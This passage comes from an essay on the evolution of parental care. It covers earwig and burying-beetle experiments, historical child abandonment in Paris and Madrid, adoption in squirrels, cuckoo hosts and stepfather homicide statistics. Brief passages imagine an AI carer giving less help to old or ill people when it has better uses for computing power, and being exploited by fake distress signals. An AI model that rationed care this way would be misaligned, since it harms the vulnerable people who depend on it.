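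The mouse result can also be explained without a conflict between mother and fetus. Removing part of any supply system would leave the fetus short, whether or not its mother's genes favoured a smaller supply. To demonstrate a conflict, researchers have to show that what one brood gains reduces the mother's later reproduction, and that the best amount differs for mother and offspring.

### An experiment on earwigs

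Kölliker, Boos and colleagues (2015), in *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment*, looked for both in the European earwig. Female earwigs guard their eggs, feed their young and lay one or two clutches in a lifetime. The team bred ten separate lines for six generations, with 2,720 females in all. They bred four lines from the half of the families whose mothers had laid the smallest share of their eggs in a second clutch, four from the half with the largest share, and two control lines from the middle half.

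The team did not select for any trait in the first brood. But if caring for that brood uses up resources a mother needs for a second, lines with small second clutches should evolve first broods that do better. By the sixth generation, the small-clutch and large-clutch lines differed by 0.64 standard deviations in the share of eggs laid second. As predicted, first-brood eggs in the small-clutch lines hatched more often and developed faster, and the young survived better and gained more weight. Mothers in the large-clutch lines became more inclined to eat their own eggs. Hatchlings in the small-clutch lines were lighter, contrary to the prediction, and the lines did not clearly differ in how fast the young developed after hatching.

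This kind of trade-off doesn't always produce conflict. Suppose every unit in the worked example brought the same benefit. If that benefit were 3, against a cost of 2, selection on both mother and child would favour putting everything into the first brood. If the benefit were 0.5, selection on both would favour stopping. Only a benefit between 1 and 2 would produce conflict, over whether the mother should have a second brood at all.

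Kölliker and colleagues found diminishing returns from care, and so a conflict over how much to give, only at the egg stage. After hatching, the returns were roughly constant and the evidence for conflict was weak. This surprised them because theorists usually model the conflict with parents feeding hungry young. They suggest that young earwigs lose less from poor care than a nestling or a baby would because they can partly fend for themselves. Data from thousands of families support the trade-off itself, but the distinction between diminishing and constant returns is less certain because it rests on averages from only three groups of lines.

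Researchers know little about how often the conflict occurs outside the laboratory. *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care* notes that few studies have found it in nature, and that researchers usually don't know whether the amount of care is closer to what is best for the young or for their parents.

### Abandoned children in Paris and Madrid

Human mothers have sometimes withdrawn care on a large scale. Women other than the mother nursed 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780, according to police figures cited in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (Hrdy, 2001). Most of these babies went to wet nurses in the countryside.

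A baby's chance of survival rose almost in proportion to what its parents paid. With a live-in nurse it was about 80 per cent, the same as with the mother's milk. A full year with a rural nurse cost about 90 livres and gave a chance of about 60 per cent. Of the babies whose mothers abandoned them at birth, only 10 to 20 per cent survived during much of this period. Six months of paid nursing before the parents stopped paying roughly doubled that rate. An artisan's wife earned perhaps 10 to 12 livres a month, and a rural nurse cost 7 or 8.

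Hrdy thinks that most parents who sent their babies to wet nurses were economising, although nineteenth-century reformers called the practice a disguised form of infanticide. Families needed the wife's labour, and they bought as much care as they could afford. Sending babies away would also have been a poor way to avoid having children, because women who didn't breastfeed soon conceived again. Mothers in the silk and butchers' trades of Lyon commonly had 12 to 16 children.

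In 1831, 24 per cent of the women who gave birth at La Maternité, a charity hospital in Paris, left their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then made one group of poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and the share who abandoned them fell to 10 per cent. The stay didn't make these women any richer, so money wasn't the only influence on whether they kept their babies. Hrdy suggests that two systems guide a mother: a conscious assessment of what she can afford, and an attachment that grows through touch and nursing. Pressure from the hospital could also explain part of the fall, and nobody knows what happened to the families later.

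Some parents who withdrew care later resumed it. *Releasing Mother's Burdens* studies the foundling hospital of Madrid between 1890 and 1935, where widows, widowers and poor married couples could leave children temporarily. Parents who had used the hospital's anonymous wheel or other routes took their children back as soon as the immediate trouble had passed. Those who had abandoned children through the Maternity Hospital took them back only after reaching some economic stability. At least the parents who came back had continued to care about their children while they couldn't look after them.

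### When mothers withdraw

Hrdy compares these mothers with other primates. In many thousands of hours of observation, no one has reported a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injuring her own infant, and abandonment is very rare. The exceptions are marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys that bear twins or triplets weighing about a fifth as much as their mother. Fathers and older offspring carry the infants most of the time. In one captive colony of tamarins, mothers abandoned their young in 12 per cent of cases when they had older offspring to help, and in 57 per cent when they had no help. They usually did so within three days of birth.

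Hrdy infers that humans evolved as cooperative breeders, with mothers relying on others to help raise their young. A child needs 10 to 13 million calories to reach independence, more than a foraging mother could supply alone. If humans did evolve this way, a mother's commitment should depend on how much help she can expect. Hrdy's later review, *Variable postpartum responsiveness among humans and other primates with "cooperative breeding"* (2016), adds the mother's physical condition, hormones, experience and security as influences. In a long-term study of wild prairie dogs, mothers abandoned about 10 per cent of litters at birth, and those mothers tended to be underweight.

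The number and spacing of births also matter. Tamarins were especially likely to abandon twins or triplets, and human mothers have sometimes given up a baby that arrived too soon after the last. In Trivers's model, a mother who lacks a helper or has a second infant gives up more for each unit of care, and caring for a weak infant brings less benefit. The early timing of abandonment also fits the model, since a mother who stops in the first days has lost less than one who stops after a year of nursing.

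### Poverty, illness or an evolved rule

Critics of this account say it attributes the effects of hardship to biology. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who studied desperately poor mothers in Brazilian shanty towns, called universal mother love a "Bourgeois Myth", and the French writer Elisabeth Badinter drew a similar lesson from the wet-nursing records. *How Does Economic Inequality Affect Infanticide Rates?* discusses the hypothesis that economic stress on parents is the main cause of infanticide, and cites a finding that poor areas have high rates. Contraception, abortion and institutions for unwanted children have also reduced infanticide dramatically, according to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, and genes could hardly have changed so fast.

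None of this rules out an evolved rule, because the rule could itself respond to hardship. Selection might have favoured mothers who withdraw care when they lack food or help, and those mothers would keep more of their babies once conditions improved. But a link between poverty and abandonment can't confirm such a rule, because loving parents with too little money might reason their way to the same decision without one. The tamarins are better evidence, since they surely don't reason about money, though they are only distantly related to us. The eight days at La Maternité help too, because a purely financial explanation would not predict so large a fall in abandonment.

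Camperio Ciani and Fontanesi (2012), in *Mothers who kill their offspring*, tested whether mental illness explains why mothers kill their children. They used 13 yes-or-no variables to classify 110 Italian cases from 1976 to 2010, in which mothers killed 123 of their children. The killings on the first day of life formed a single cluster. These mothers were relatively young and poor, had no partner and showed no mental illness. They killed without violence or abandoned the baby, tried to hide the body, and never attempted suicide afterwards. Mothers who killed older children commonly had a mental illness, used violence, made no attempt to hide the body, and killed themselves or tried to.

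Illness therefore explains many of the later killings but not the earliest ones. Camperio Ciani and Fontanesi conclude that killing a newborn is an adaptation that saves resources for later children. Their data don't establish that, because the mothers' consistent profile doesn't show whether they went on to raise more children. Fear and shame could also lead a woman with no partner to hide a body. The case that maternal commitment depends on circumstances is much stronger than the case that selection favoured killing itself.

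### What a faithful copy would contain

Conditional care can still be intense. Hrdy cites Nisa, a !Kung woman from southern Africa in whose population half of the children died before adulthood. All five of Nisa's children died, and she described unbearable grief each time. A faithful copy of maternal care would include concern this strong, but also a tendency to give less when the recipient has poor prospects or the carer has better uses for its resources.

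Both conditions would matter in an AI system. In the worked example, the mother stops at 12/c units, where c is how much each unit of care takes away from her other aims. If c rose from 2 to 6, she would stop at two units instead of six. A system much more capable than people might find very valuable uses for energy and computing power, which would raise c. It might also have so much of both that helping people would take little away from its other aims. Sensitivity to prospects is more troubling, because maternal care evolved to follow reproductive returns. A system that copied it literally would give least to people who are old or incurably ill, who often need protection most.

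Developers could try to copy only the attachment and leave out the assessment that comes before it. Monkeys and apes that bear one infant at a time are a closer precedent for this than humans. According to Hrdy, once such a newborn has clung to its mother's fur and found the breast, the mother carries it no matter what, and she may go on carrying it for days after it has died. But an ape mother nurses a single infant for four years or more, so she has few competing demands on her care. An AI system would have many such demands if it served millions of people as well as its owners' other aims.

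## Burying beetles prevented from caring for their young

A mother who rations her care still leaves more descendants than one who gives none, so selection maintains care even while limiting it. In 2014 zoologists at the University of Cambridge began an experiment that took away this advantage. They bred burying beetles for 48 generations and, in half the populations, removed the parents before the eggs hatched. At intervals they let parents stay with their young again and measured how much care they still gave.

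### Care in the wild

The burying beetle *Nicrophorus vespilloides* breeds on the body of a mouse or small bird. A male and a female strip off the fur or feathers, coat the flesh with antimicrobial fluids, roll it into a ball and bury it as a nest. The female lays her eggs in the soil nearby. About three days after the pair meet, the larvae hatch and crawl to the nest, where a parent often bites a hole in the flesh to let them in. The parents then guard the larvae and feed them regurgitated carrion. Larvae beg by rearing up and touching a parent with their legs. Males take the lead in making the nest, and females do more of the feeding. Both kinds of work shorten the parents' lives.

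The larvae can also feed themselves, and in the laboratory some survive without any care after hatching. Parents vary widely in how long they stay. For *A sustained change in the supply of parental care causes adaptive evolution*, Jarrett, Evans and colleagues (2018) put 34 wild-caught pairs in boxes with one-way exits. Both parents left before the eggs hatched in two pairs, and both stayed until the larvae crawled away to pupate in five.

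### The experiment

The team interbred beetles from four Cambridgeshire woods and founded four populations from the offspring. In two "Full Care" populations, both parents stayed with the larvae throughout their development. In the other two, "No Care" populations, the researchers removed both parents 53 hours after pairing, when the nest was ready and the female had laid her eggs but no larvae had hatched. No Care larvae had a nest their parents had prepared, but no parent guarded or fed them.

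Removing the parents broke the link between how much they tended to care for larvae and how many young they left. A No Care beetle that would have fed its larvae had no advantage over one that would have deserted them. The one exception was in the sixth generation, when the team let No Care parents stay to reduce the spread of mites from parents to young (Schrader, Jarrett and colleagues, 2017, *Adaptation to a novel family environment*).

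Many No Care broods died at first, but over 13 generations the share of No Care pairs with at least one surviving larva rose almost to the Full Care level.

### What happened when parents could stay

Bladon and colleagues let No Care parents stay with their larvae again at generations 24, 43 and 48. In the first two tests, each breeding box had an escape chamber that a parent could enter at any time, and the researchers recorded when it did. They also moved many pairs to other pairs' nests and eggs, sometimes from the other type of population, to separate the parents' influence on the brood from the larvae's own.

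By generation 43, No Care males left their broods sooner than Full Care males. At any given moment, a No Care male still with the brood was about 76 per cent more likely to leave than a Full Care male (hazard ratio 1.758). No Care and Full Care females did not differ significantly in how long they stayed, though females generally left earlier when their partners did.

Broods were slightly lighter if the parents tending them came from a No Care population. They were also slightly lighter if the larvae themselves came from one, regardless of who tended them. Brood weight depended on how long the mother stayed, but how long the father stayed had no detectable effect.

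The parents' origin still affected weight after the analysis controlled for how long the mother stayed. No Care parents may therefore have done less for the larvae while present. The researchers timed attendance but did not count feeds, so they could have missed a decline in what mothers did.

To test begging at generation 48, the team placed 15 newly hatched larvae with an unrelated foster mother. A day later they killed her by freezing, thawed her and pinned her in the posture of a feeding parent. They released the larvae around her and recorded their behaviour once a minute for ten minutes. No Care larvae begged less than Full Care larvae, whichever type of population the foster mother came from.

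An earlier experiment on separate populations, founded from beetles caught in 2012, had hinted at this result. In *Using experimental evolution to study adaptations for life within the family*, Schrader, Jarrett and Kilner tested one pair of populations after four generations of the two treatments and another pair after seven. The table gives the percentage of beetle pairs that raised at least one larva.

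| Test conditions | No Care, 4 generations | Full Care, 4 generations | No Care, 7 generations | Full Care, 7 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents removed | 50 | 34 | 70 | 52 |
| Parents present | 80 | 93 | 88 | 97 |

No Care beetles did better without care and worse with it. The groups with parents present had only 25 to 30 pairs each, so a few broods could shift those percentages noticeably. Still, the families seem to have become less suited to care within a few generations.

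### Why fathers and larvae changed but mothers did not

Bladon and colleagues explain the pattern by the alternatives open to each family member. A larva can beg or feed itself, but can't easily do both at once. In the No Care populations, begging brought no food, and larvae that didn't feed themselves soon died. Selection therefore strongly favoured larvae that were quick to feed themselves, and their descendants kept doing so even when a parent was there to feed them.

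Fathers could instead put more effort into the nest. Earlier research had found that males with a genetic tendency to maintain the nest after hatching tend to feed larvae less, so selection for better nest-making could have reduced male care as a side effect. In the wild, a father who leaves early can also look for another carcass, but that can't explain the change in the laboratory, where each beetle bred only once.

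A mother's main contribution before her young hatch is her eggs. She might in principle lay larger eggs at the expense of later care. But a female that received no care as a larva grows up small and lays small eggs, which would mask much of any genetic difference in egg size. Selection therefore had little to act on in mothers that could substitute for care.

The team had predicted that both parents would care for their young for less time, and explained the difference between the sexes only after seeing the result. *Selection on the joint actions of pairs leads to divergent adaptation* (Jarrett, Mashoodh and colleagues, 2024) independently supports that explanation. In mixed pairs made after 15 generations, those with a No Care male prepared the nest faster, whichever population the female came from. Males had become better at the work before hatching, and they were also the sex whose later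 care declined.

### What replaced the missing care

The hole in the nest mattered most for the survival of larvae without parents. In *Evolutionary change in the construction of the nursery environment*, Duarte, Rebar and colleagues (2021) examined nests after 13 generations, when they removed the parents. They found a hole in 61 per cent of No Care nests and 30 per cent of Full Care nests. They then left larvae to grow up alone on these nests. At least one larva survived on 96 per cent of the nests with a hole and 79 per cent of those without one.

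The tendency to bite holes early was inherited, and not just a result of growing up without parents. When the team let some No Care parents stay with their young for one generation, those offspring still made early holes in 59 per cent of their own nests. No Care nests were also rounder, which had no detectable benefit for the larvae and may simply reflect faster work. The antimicrobial strength of the parents' fluids did not change.

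Jarrett and colleagues, the team that had timed the wild pairs, also found that No Care larvae had larger mandibles for their body size than Full Care larvae, especially among the smallest. No Care larvae also survived better than Full Care larvae on nests with neither a hole nor a parent. Wild larvae, however, had larger mandibles than either group. All the laboratory larvae had some help from their parents, if only with the nest, and mandibles seem to have shrunk in both groups but less in the No Care populations.

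Larvae that reach the nest at the same time can work together to open it. In *Adaptive evolution of synchronous egg-hatching* (Jarrett, Rebar and colleagues, 2018), broods without parents survived more often if all ten larvae arrived at once than if they arrived over 28 hours. After 22 generations, more of the eggs in No Care clutches hatched early in the hatching period, which would make the first group of larvae to reach the nest larger.

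In *An evolutionary switch from sibling rivalry to sibling cooperation*, Rebar, Bailey and colleagues tested how larvae affected one another by putting five from one family with five unrelated larvae on a nest without parents. They weighed all the larvae when they left the nest. From the paper's estimates, a No Care larva reached about 158 milligrams among No Care companions but only 134 among Full Care companions. Full Care larvae also grew heavier beside No Care companions. The researchers inferred cooperation from these weights; they did not see the larvae help each other. Larvae may help by breaking up the flesh or secreting fluids that slow the growth of microbes.

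When each population was raised under its usual conditions, No Care and Full Care larvae of that generation reached similar weights. But the No Care population recovered because larvae that couldn't manage alone died in each generation. People who lost an AI carer could learn to cope in other ways, and they would have to, because nobody would accept a recovery that depended on such deaths.

### How care makes its recipients need it

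Care shields weak young from selection, so harmful gene variants can persist in them. Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues (2023) tested this after 20 generations in *Parental care results in a greater mutation load*. A mutation load is the burden of harmful variants a population carries. Many of these variants do little damage unless an animal inherits a copy from each parent, which is more likely when the parents are siblings. The team therefore mated siblings for up to eight generations, in families from both types of population, and let half of the families receive care after hatching.

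All the inbred lines eventually died out. Without care, lines from the Full Care populations died out sooner than lines from the No Care populations, with half of them gone one generation earlier. With care, the two kinds of line lasted equally long. Pascoal and colleagues conclude that the Full Care populations carried more harmful variants and that care hid their effects. Because 20 generations is a short time for new mutations to accumulate, they think most of these variants were present in the founders and that selection had removed more of them from the No Care populations. They say inherited chemical changes to DNA could also have contributed, and *Gene body methylation evolves during the sustained loss of parental care* reports such changes in the same populations.

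A larger mutation load appears to weaken beetles' ability to grow up without parents more than their ability to cope with hardship in general. Bladon, Pascoal and Kilner (2024), in *Can recent evolutionary history promote resilience to environmental change?*, kept young adults at 22, 25 or 28 °C after 45 generations. Overall, 94 per cent of Full Care beetles survived to maturity, compared with 87 per cent of No Care beetles, and the gap was much the same at every temperature.

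Pascoal and colleagues suggest this process helps explain why species seldom lose parental care once they have it. Care allows harmful variants to persist, and the young that carry them depend more on care. This raises B in Hamilton's rule, so selection for parental care becomes stronger.

Selection on an unrelated carer with no stake in the young would not change in this way. As the young became more dependent on such a carer, losing its care would harm them more but would be no less likely.

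### Two populations and 48 generations

Each treatment had only two populations. All four descended from 671 offspring of 32 pairs, so they began with slightly different samples of gene variants and then drifted apart by chance. Measuring hundreds of beetles can make it more certain that two populations differ, but it can't show whether the treatment or chance caused the difference. The team paired each No Care population with a Full Care population that bred at the same time. Even if chance alone separated the populations, the No Care population would score lower in both pairs one time in four.

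The evidence is stronger for the early changes than for the later ones. Jarrett and colleagues, who made the mixed pairs, report that all the adaptations of the first 20 generations appeared in both replicates. But by the time of the heat test, the replicate a beetle came from explained more of its response than whether its ancestors had received care. The decline in male care was also measured in this later period, at generation 43.

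Forty-eight generations is very little time for new mutations to arise or for unused behaviour to decay. The experiment mostly changed how common existing genetic variants were, and the founders had many variants because the team had deliberately mixed several wild populations. Duarte and colleagues warn that wild beetles might respond more slowly for this reason. A lineage whose mothers still stay with their larvae after 42 generations could also lose the behaviour after thousands.

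### Unused care and costly care

The researchers prevented mothers from giving care, rather than letting them continue it without any benefit to their fitness. A No Care mother may have inherited a strong tendency to feed larvae, but she never met any, so she spent no time or energy on them that selection could act against. If she had kept feeding larvae that did nothing for her fitness, she would have spent that time and energy, and selection would have favoured females that fed less.

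The Full Care populations don't show this loss either. Each pair bred only once, so a parent that wore itself out caring for one brood would not have raised another anyway.

Preventing care also created a selection pressure that would not exist if care merely went unrewarded. Many of the larvae left alone died, so selection favored any trait that could substitute for a parent, and male care may have declined as a by-product. The experiment could therefore understate how fast care disappears when it is a burden that brings no benefit, and overstate how fast it disappears when it is simply unused.

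Domestic animals come closer to the case where care burdens the parent, since their mothers do meet their young. Breeders often rear neglected young themselves or give them to better mothers, so a poor mother can still leave descendants. Bladon and colleagues note that wild Norway rats retrieve their pups more efficiently than domestic ones, and that some strains of canary and zebra finch can no longer raise their young to independence. The bird examples come from breeders' handbooks, and breeders select for other qualities too, so we can't tell from these examples how quickly the birds lost this ability or whether the burden of care caused the loss.

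An AI system that helps people every day would give something up to do so, because each act of help uses computing power or time that could serve another aim. A disposition to protect people in an emergency that never comes would be closer to the care of a No Care mother. A better beetle experiment for the first case would let parents tend larvae in every generation but always give them another pair's brood. It would also let adults breed several times, so that a parent exhausted by one brood would have fewer young later.

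## Adopters, stepparents and cuckoo hosts

Many animals and people raise young that are not their own. By Hamilton's rule, a carer gains nothing from raising strangers (r = 0) and only a little from raising distant relatives. Yet some of these carers feed and protect the young for as long as a parent would.

### Squirrels that adopt orphans

Adult red squirrels live alone on territories that they defend all year. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, recorded 54,785 behavioural observations in the Yukon. Apart from mating and family contact, only 307 were physical encounters between adults, and all were chases. A squirrel that adopts an orphan therefore doesn't gain a helper or a larger group, as a social animal might, which makes it easier to test whether adoption follows Hamilton's rule.

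Over 19 years the team followed 2,230 litters and found five cases in which a female nursed another female's pup until weaning. All five females were related to the pup they adopted. Their relatedness, traced through mothers only, was at least one eighth in three cases and at least one quarter in the other two. Each orphan had two to four nursing females close enough to adopt it, and only one of them was kin. If one of these females had adopted each orphan at random, all five orphans would have gone to relatives only about 1 per cent of the time. In 29 other litters the mother died and no neighbour adopted a pup, although at least one was nursing. Only two of those litters had a relative nearby.

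The team then estimated what each female stood to gain or lose. A pup's chance of surviving to the next spring falls as its litter grows. The published results imply chances of about 32 per cent in a litter of two, 28 per cent in a litter of three and 25 per cent in a litter of four. The calculation assumes that an orphan dies if nobody adopts it. Suppose that a mother of two takes in an orphan to which she is related by one eighth:

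- Each of her own pups loses 3.5 percentage points of survival. She is related to them by one half, so the cost is 2 × 0.035 × ½ = 0.035.
- The orphan gains a 28 per cent chance of survival, so the benefit is 0.28 × ⅛, which is also 0.035.

Before rounding, the benefit exceeds the cost by 0.0002. For a mother of three, the cost rises to 0.053 and the benefit falls to 0.031, so selection would favour refusing. Two of the five adopters were mothers of two, and both relatives who did not adopt were mothers of three. Two other adopters had just lost their litters and still had milk, so they had no pups of their own to lose out to the orphan. The fifth already had four pups, but a genetic test showed that her relatedness to the orphan was 0.37.

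This is a close fit for a wild population, but it rests on only seven females with an orphaned relative nearby, and a margin of 0.0002 is too small to mean much. By the same calculation, the two mothers who had lost their litters would have gained by adopting a second orphan, but neither did.

Squirrels don't do these calculations, and nobody knows what cue they use instead. When researchers moved pups between nests, foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own, so a mother seems to feed whatever pups are already in her nest. Gorrell and colleagues suggest that an adopting squirrel recognises the dead neighbour, rather than the orphan, as kin. But Shonfield (2017) found that squirrels responded no differently to the spontaneous territorial calls of kin and non-kin, so if they do recognise related neighbours, it may be only in some situations.

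Eastern grey kangaroos adopt more often than red squirrels (3 per cent against 0.2 per cent), and the young they adopt are not close relatives. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* attributes this to mothers mistaking other females' young for their own. Part of the evidence is that adoption was more common when the kangaroos were crowded together. Adoption didn't improve the young's survival. After the switch, though, adoptive mothers and young stayed as close to each other as biological pairs did. According to *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, biologists have reported adoption in 120 mammal species but still don't know whether adopting non-kin benefits the adopter.

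### Why a warbler feeds a cuckoo

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of small songbirds. After hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the host raises only the cuckoo. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports 276 host species. Under Hamilton's rule, this is about the worst exchange possible for the host, because it loses its whole brood and raises an unrelated chick (r = 0).

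Hosts feed a cuckoo chick because it begs. Parents of helpless chicks bring food in response to begging calls and gestures, which reflect hunger fairly accurately among siblings. Begging takes energy and can attract predators, and a chick that exaggerates its hunger takes food from siblings that share its genes. A cuckoo chick has no siblings in the nest, so it lacks that last restraint. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* notes that one cuckoo chick stimulates a pair of reed warblers as strongly as a whole brood of their own would, although its own finding is that exaggerated calls can reduce care in a species that cuckoos seldom use.

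Some cuckoos adjust their begging calls to suit their hosts. Horsfield's bronze cuckoo usually grows up with fairy-wrens and begs like a fairy-wren chick. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos to the nests of thornbills, and the chicks gradually changed their calls until they sounded like young thornbills. Begging can even work on birds that never had the chick in their nest. In *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults*, magpies other than the foster parents provided 43 per cent of the observed feedings. An AI system that protected people in response to signs of distress could have the same weakness if somebody learned to produce stronger signs than real need does.

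A warbler can't tell that a chick several times the size of its own is a stranger. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* notes that hosts often can't recognise foreign chicks, while many can recognise and reject foreign eggs. The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that the difference lies in what a bird can safely learn. A host that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch will see mostly its own eggs, even if a cuckoo has added one. If it learned what its chicks look like in the same way, and its first nest held a cuckoo, it would see only the cuckoo and might then reject its own chicks every year afterwards.

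A host also gains less by rejecting the cuckoo chick than by rejecting the egg. Once the chick has emptied the nest, the host's own brood is already lost. Refusing to feed the chick only spares the host the remaining weeks of work and perhaps lets it nest again.

### Accepting foreign eggs

Some hosts accept cuckoo eggs too, and biologists have two main explanations. One is evolutionary lag, meaning that rejecting the eggs would benefit hosts but hasn't had time to evolve. The other is that rejection does more harm than good, because hosts that remove suspicious eggs sometimes throw out or damage their own. *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* describes both kinds of damage and argues that hosts should adjust their defences to the threat.

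A simple calculation shows how the cost could matter. Suppose a host lays four eggs, a cuckoo removes one when it lays, and a host that rejects the cuckoo's egg saves the other three. Suppose too that a host inclined to reject loses 0.2 of its own eggs on average in a nest without a cuckoo. If cuckoos use a share p of the nests, rejection pays when

3p > 0.2(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 6 per cent.

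At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, the share of reed warbler nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 24 per cent in 1985 to 1 per cent in 2012, as cuckoos declined across England. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, tested the warblers' response by putting painted resin eggs into their nests. In 1985 and 1986 the warblers rejected 31 of 42 eggs that looked unlike their own, compared with 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. The share of pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo also fell, from at least 90 per cent in the 1980s to fewer than half. They mobbed models of jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive.

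The warblers probably changed their behaviour without much change in their genes. In the 1980s they rejected only 1 of 25 eggs painted to resemble their own, but 9 of 23 when they had first seen a model cuckoo at the nest. Individual pairs were also more likely to reject unfamiliar eggs when cuckoos were using more nests at the time of laying. Thorogood and Davies conclude that selection has favoured flexible defences, because the risk from cuckoos varies between sites and even within a bird's short life. This supports the explanation that rejecting eggs has drawbacks for the birds, since they would otherwise have no reason to stop when cuckoos became rare.

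Other hosts have kept their defences for much longer. People introduced the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird, to Hawaii about a century ago, and it has bred there without cuckoos since. In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* (2014), Yang, Liu and colleagues put plain white model eggs into its nests. The Hawaiian birds rejected all 17 eggs, not counting one nest that the parents deserted, and birds in China, where cuckoos are present, rejected all 19. A plain white egg is easy to spot among speckled ones, so the test could have missed a decline in the birds' ability to recognise eggs that look more like their own.

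The leiothrix eggs had changed. By some measures of colour, eggs within a Hawaiian clutch matched less closely, and clutches from different females were more alike. Both changes would make a foreign egg harder to detect. Village weaverbirds on Hispaniola and Mauritius show a similar pattern. They can still recognise foreign eggs, but the appearance of their own eggs no longer helps them much. So a defence can become less effective even when the behaviour behind it persists.

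Testing with model eggs can also exaggerate the loss of a defence. The plain prinia, another small songbird, has escaped cuckoo parasitism on Taiwan. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations* reports that it rejects real foreign eggs there about as often as on the mainland, but rejects heavy model eggs less often. The Wicken Fen warblers may likewise still recognise foreign eggs but be less willing to make the effort to remove them.

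Lag can be short where cuckoos are a new threat. Yang and colleagues cite azure-winged magpies whose rejection rate rose from zero to between 30 and 60 per cent within 20 years of first contact with cuckoos. They think this is too fast for genetic change and attribute it to birds learning from one another. Lag may still explain why other hosts accept foreign eggs, but acceptance alone isn't enough to show it.

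None of these defences changes the feeding response. Even in 1985, about three quarters of the warbler nests at Wicken Fen had no cuckoo, and in those nests the same response helped the parents raise their own young. A warbler that was slow to answer begging calls would starve its own chicks far more often than it would avoid feeding a cuckoo.

### Stepparents

Animals also encounter unrelated young when they take a new mate. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* (Daly and Perry, 2022) describes how such animals may kill the young, ignore them or care for them. When a male langur, an Indian monkey, takes over a troop, he often kills the nursing infants, which makes their mothers fertile again sooner. Among birds, the response seems to depend on how valuable the new partnership is. Migratory songbirds with little chance of breeding with the same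 partner next year gain little by feeding a predecessor's chicks, and they commonly kill them. Where pairs can last for years, a widowed parent can make care for its chicks a condition of pairing up again, so the newcomer's care works as courtship.

Bluebird stepfathers sometimes feed the chicks, but much less than fathers do. Daly and Perry think human stepparents are similar, investing less than birth parents on average but more than nothing. In studies of household spending in the United States, children with stepmothers had fewer medical check-ups and less money spent on their food, while children with stepfathers had less spent on large items such as tuition. A stepparent's care can be warm and last for decades, but where it depends on the other parent's goodwill, it can weaken if the adults' relationship weakens.

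The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that this difference in feeling also affects violence. They held that parental love lets people tolerate years of effort for which a child gives little back, and that a stepparent is less likely to feel that love for a particular child. A crying infant would then be more likely to provoke rage. Their *Reply to David Buller* (around 2005) reports that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, genetic fathers each year beat to death 2.6 of every million children under five who lived with them. For stepfathers the rate was 321.6 per million, more than 120 times as high, though still less than one death a year for every 3,000 such children. Daly and Perry regard these killings as a by-product of weaker attachment, not an adaptation, since a man who kills his partner's child probably damages his own prospects.

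The philosopher David Buller suggested that officials notice violence by stepfathers and overlook the same violence by genetic fathers. Daly and Wilson reply that genetic fathers would have to have committed more than 500 undetected killings a year to equalise the Canadian rates. But fewer than 400 young children died each year from all causes other than disease and congenital conditions. Children's own reports also show a difference. In a Korean survey, 40 per cent of schoolchildren with a stepparent said they had been severely beaten, compared with 7 per cent of those living with both birth parents.

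Reporting bias can't explain a gap that large, but later studies have found smaller gaps. *Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson) compared police records from England and Wales with three large surveys of families. *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) examined 174 killings of children by fathers and stepfathers over 45 years. The table compares the risk from stepfathers with the risk from genetic fathers, who in Temrin's comparison all lived with the child's mother.

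| Place and period | Children and killings counted | Relative risk from stepfathers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1974–1990 (Daly and Wilson) | Under 5, fatal beatings | More than 120 times |
| England and Wales, 2000–2015 (Nobes and colleagues) | Under 5, all killings | 16 times |
| England and Wales, 2000–2015 | Under 5, father living with the child | 11 times |
| England and Wales, 2000–2015 | Under 5, father living with the child, adjusted for his age | 6 times |
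| England and Wales, 2000–2015 | 5 to 17, father living with the child | No difference |
| Sweden, 1965–2009 (Temrin) | Under 5, all killings | Nearly 6 times |

Part of the gap between the Canadian and English figures comes from what the researchers counted. Among men who killed young children in England and Wales, stepfathers were about twice as likely as genetic fathers to have beaten the child to death, so counting only beatings would roughly double the figure of 16. Police also recorded some mothers' casual boyfriends as stepfathers, while the family surveys included only men who lived with the child. This overstates the risk from stepfathers, so the figure falls to 11 when Nobes and colleagues count only men who lived with the child.

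### Young fathers, violent fathers and stepfathers

The dispute over confounding is harder to settle. Stepfathers are younger on average than genetic fathers, and young men are more likely to kill children, related or not. Adjusting for age reduces the English figure to about six, but this estimate rests on only 11 killings by stepfathers, and the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 12. Daly (2022), in *“Cinderella Effects” in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large*, still defends a hundredfold difference for fatal beatings of small children. Nobes (2023), in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”*, accepts that young stepchildren are at greater risk but thinks that age and other confounders probably explain most or all of the difference in risk.

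One such factor may be a history of violence. In Sweden, 7.8 per cent of stepfathers had a conviction for violence, against 3.5 per cent of fathers who lived with their children's mother. Single fathers had almost the same rate as stepfathers, 7.7 per cent. Although these men were raising their own genetic children, the young children in their care faced an even higher risk of being killed than stepchildren did, about ten times that of children living with both birth parents.

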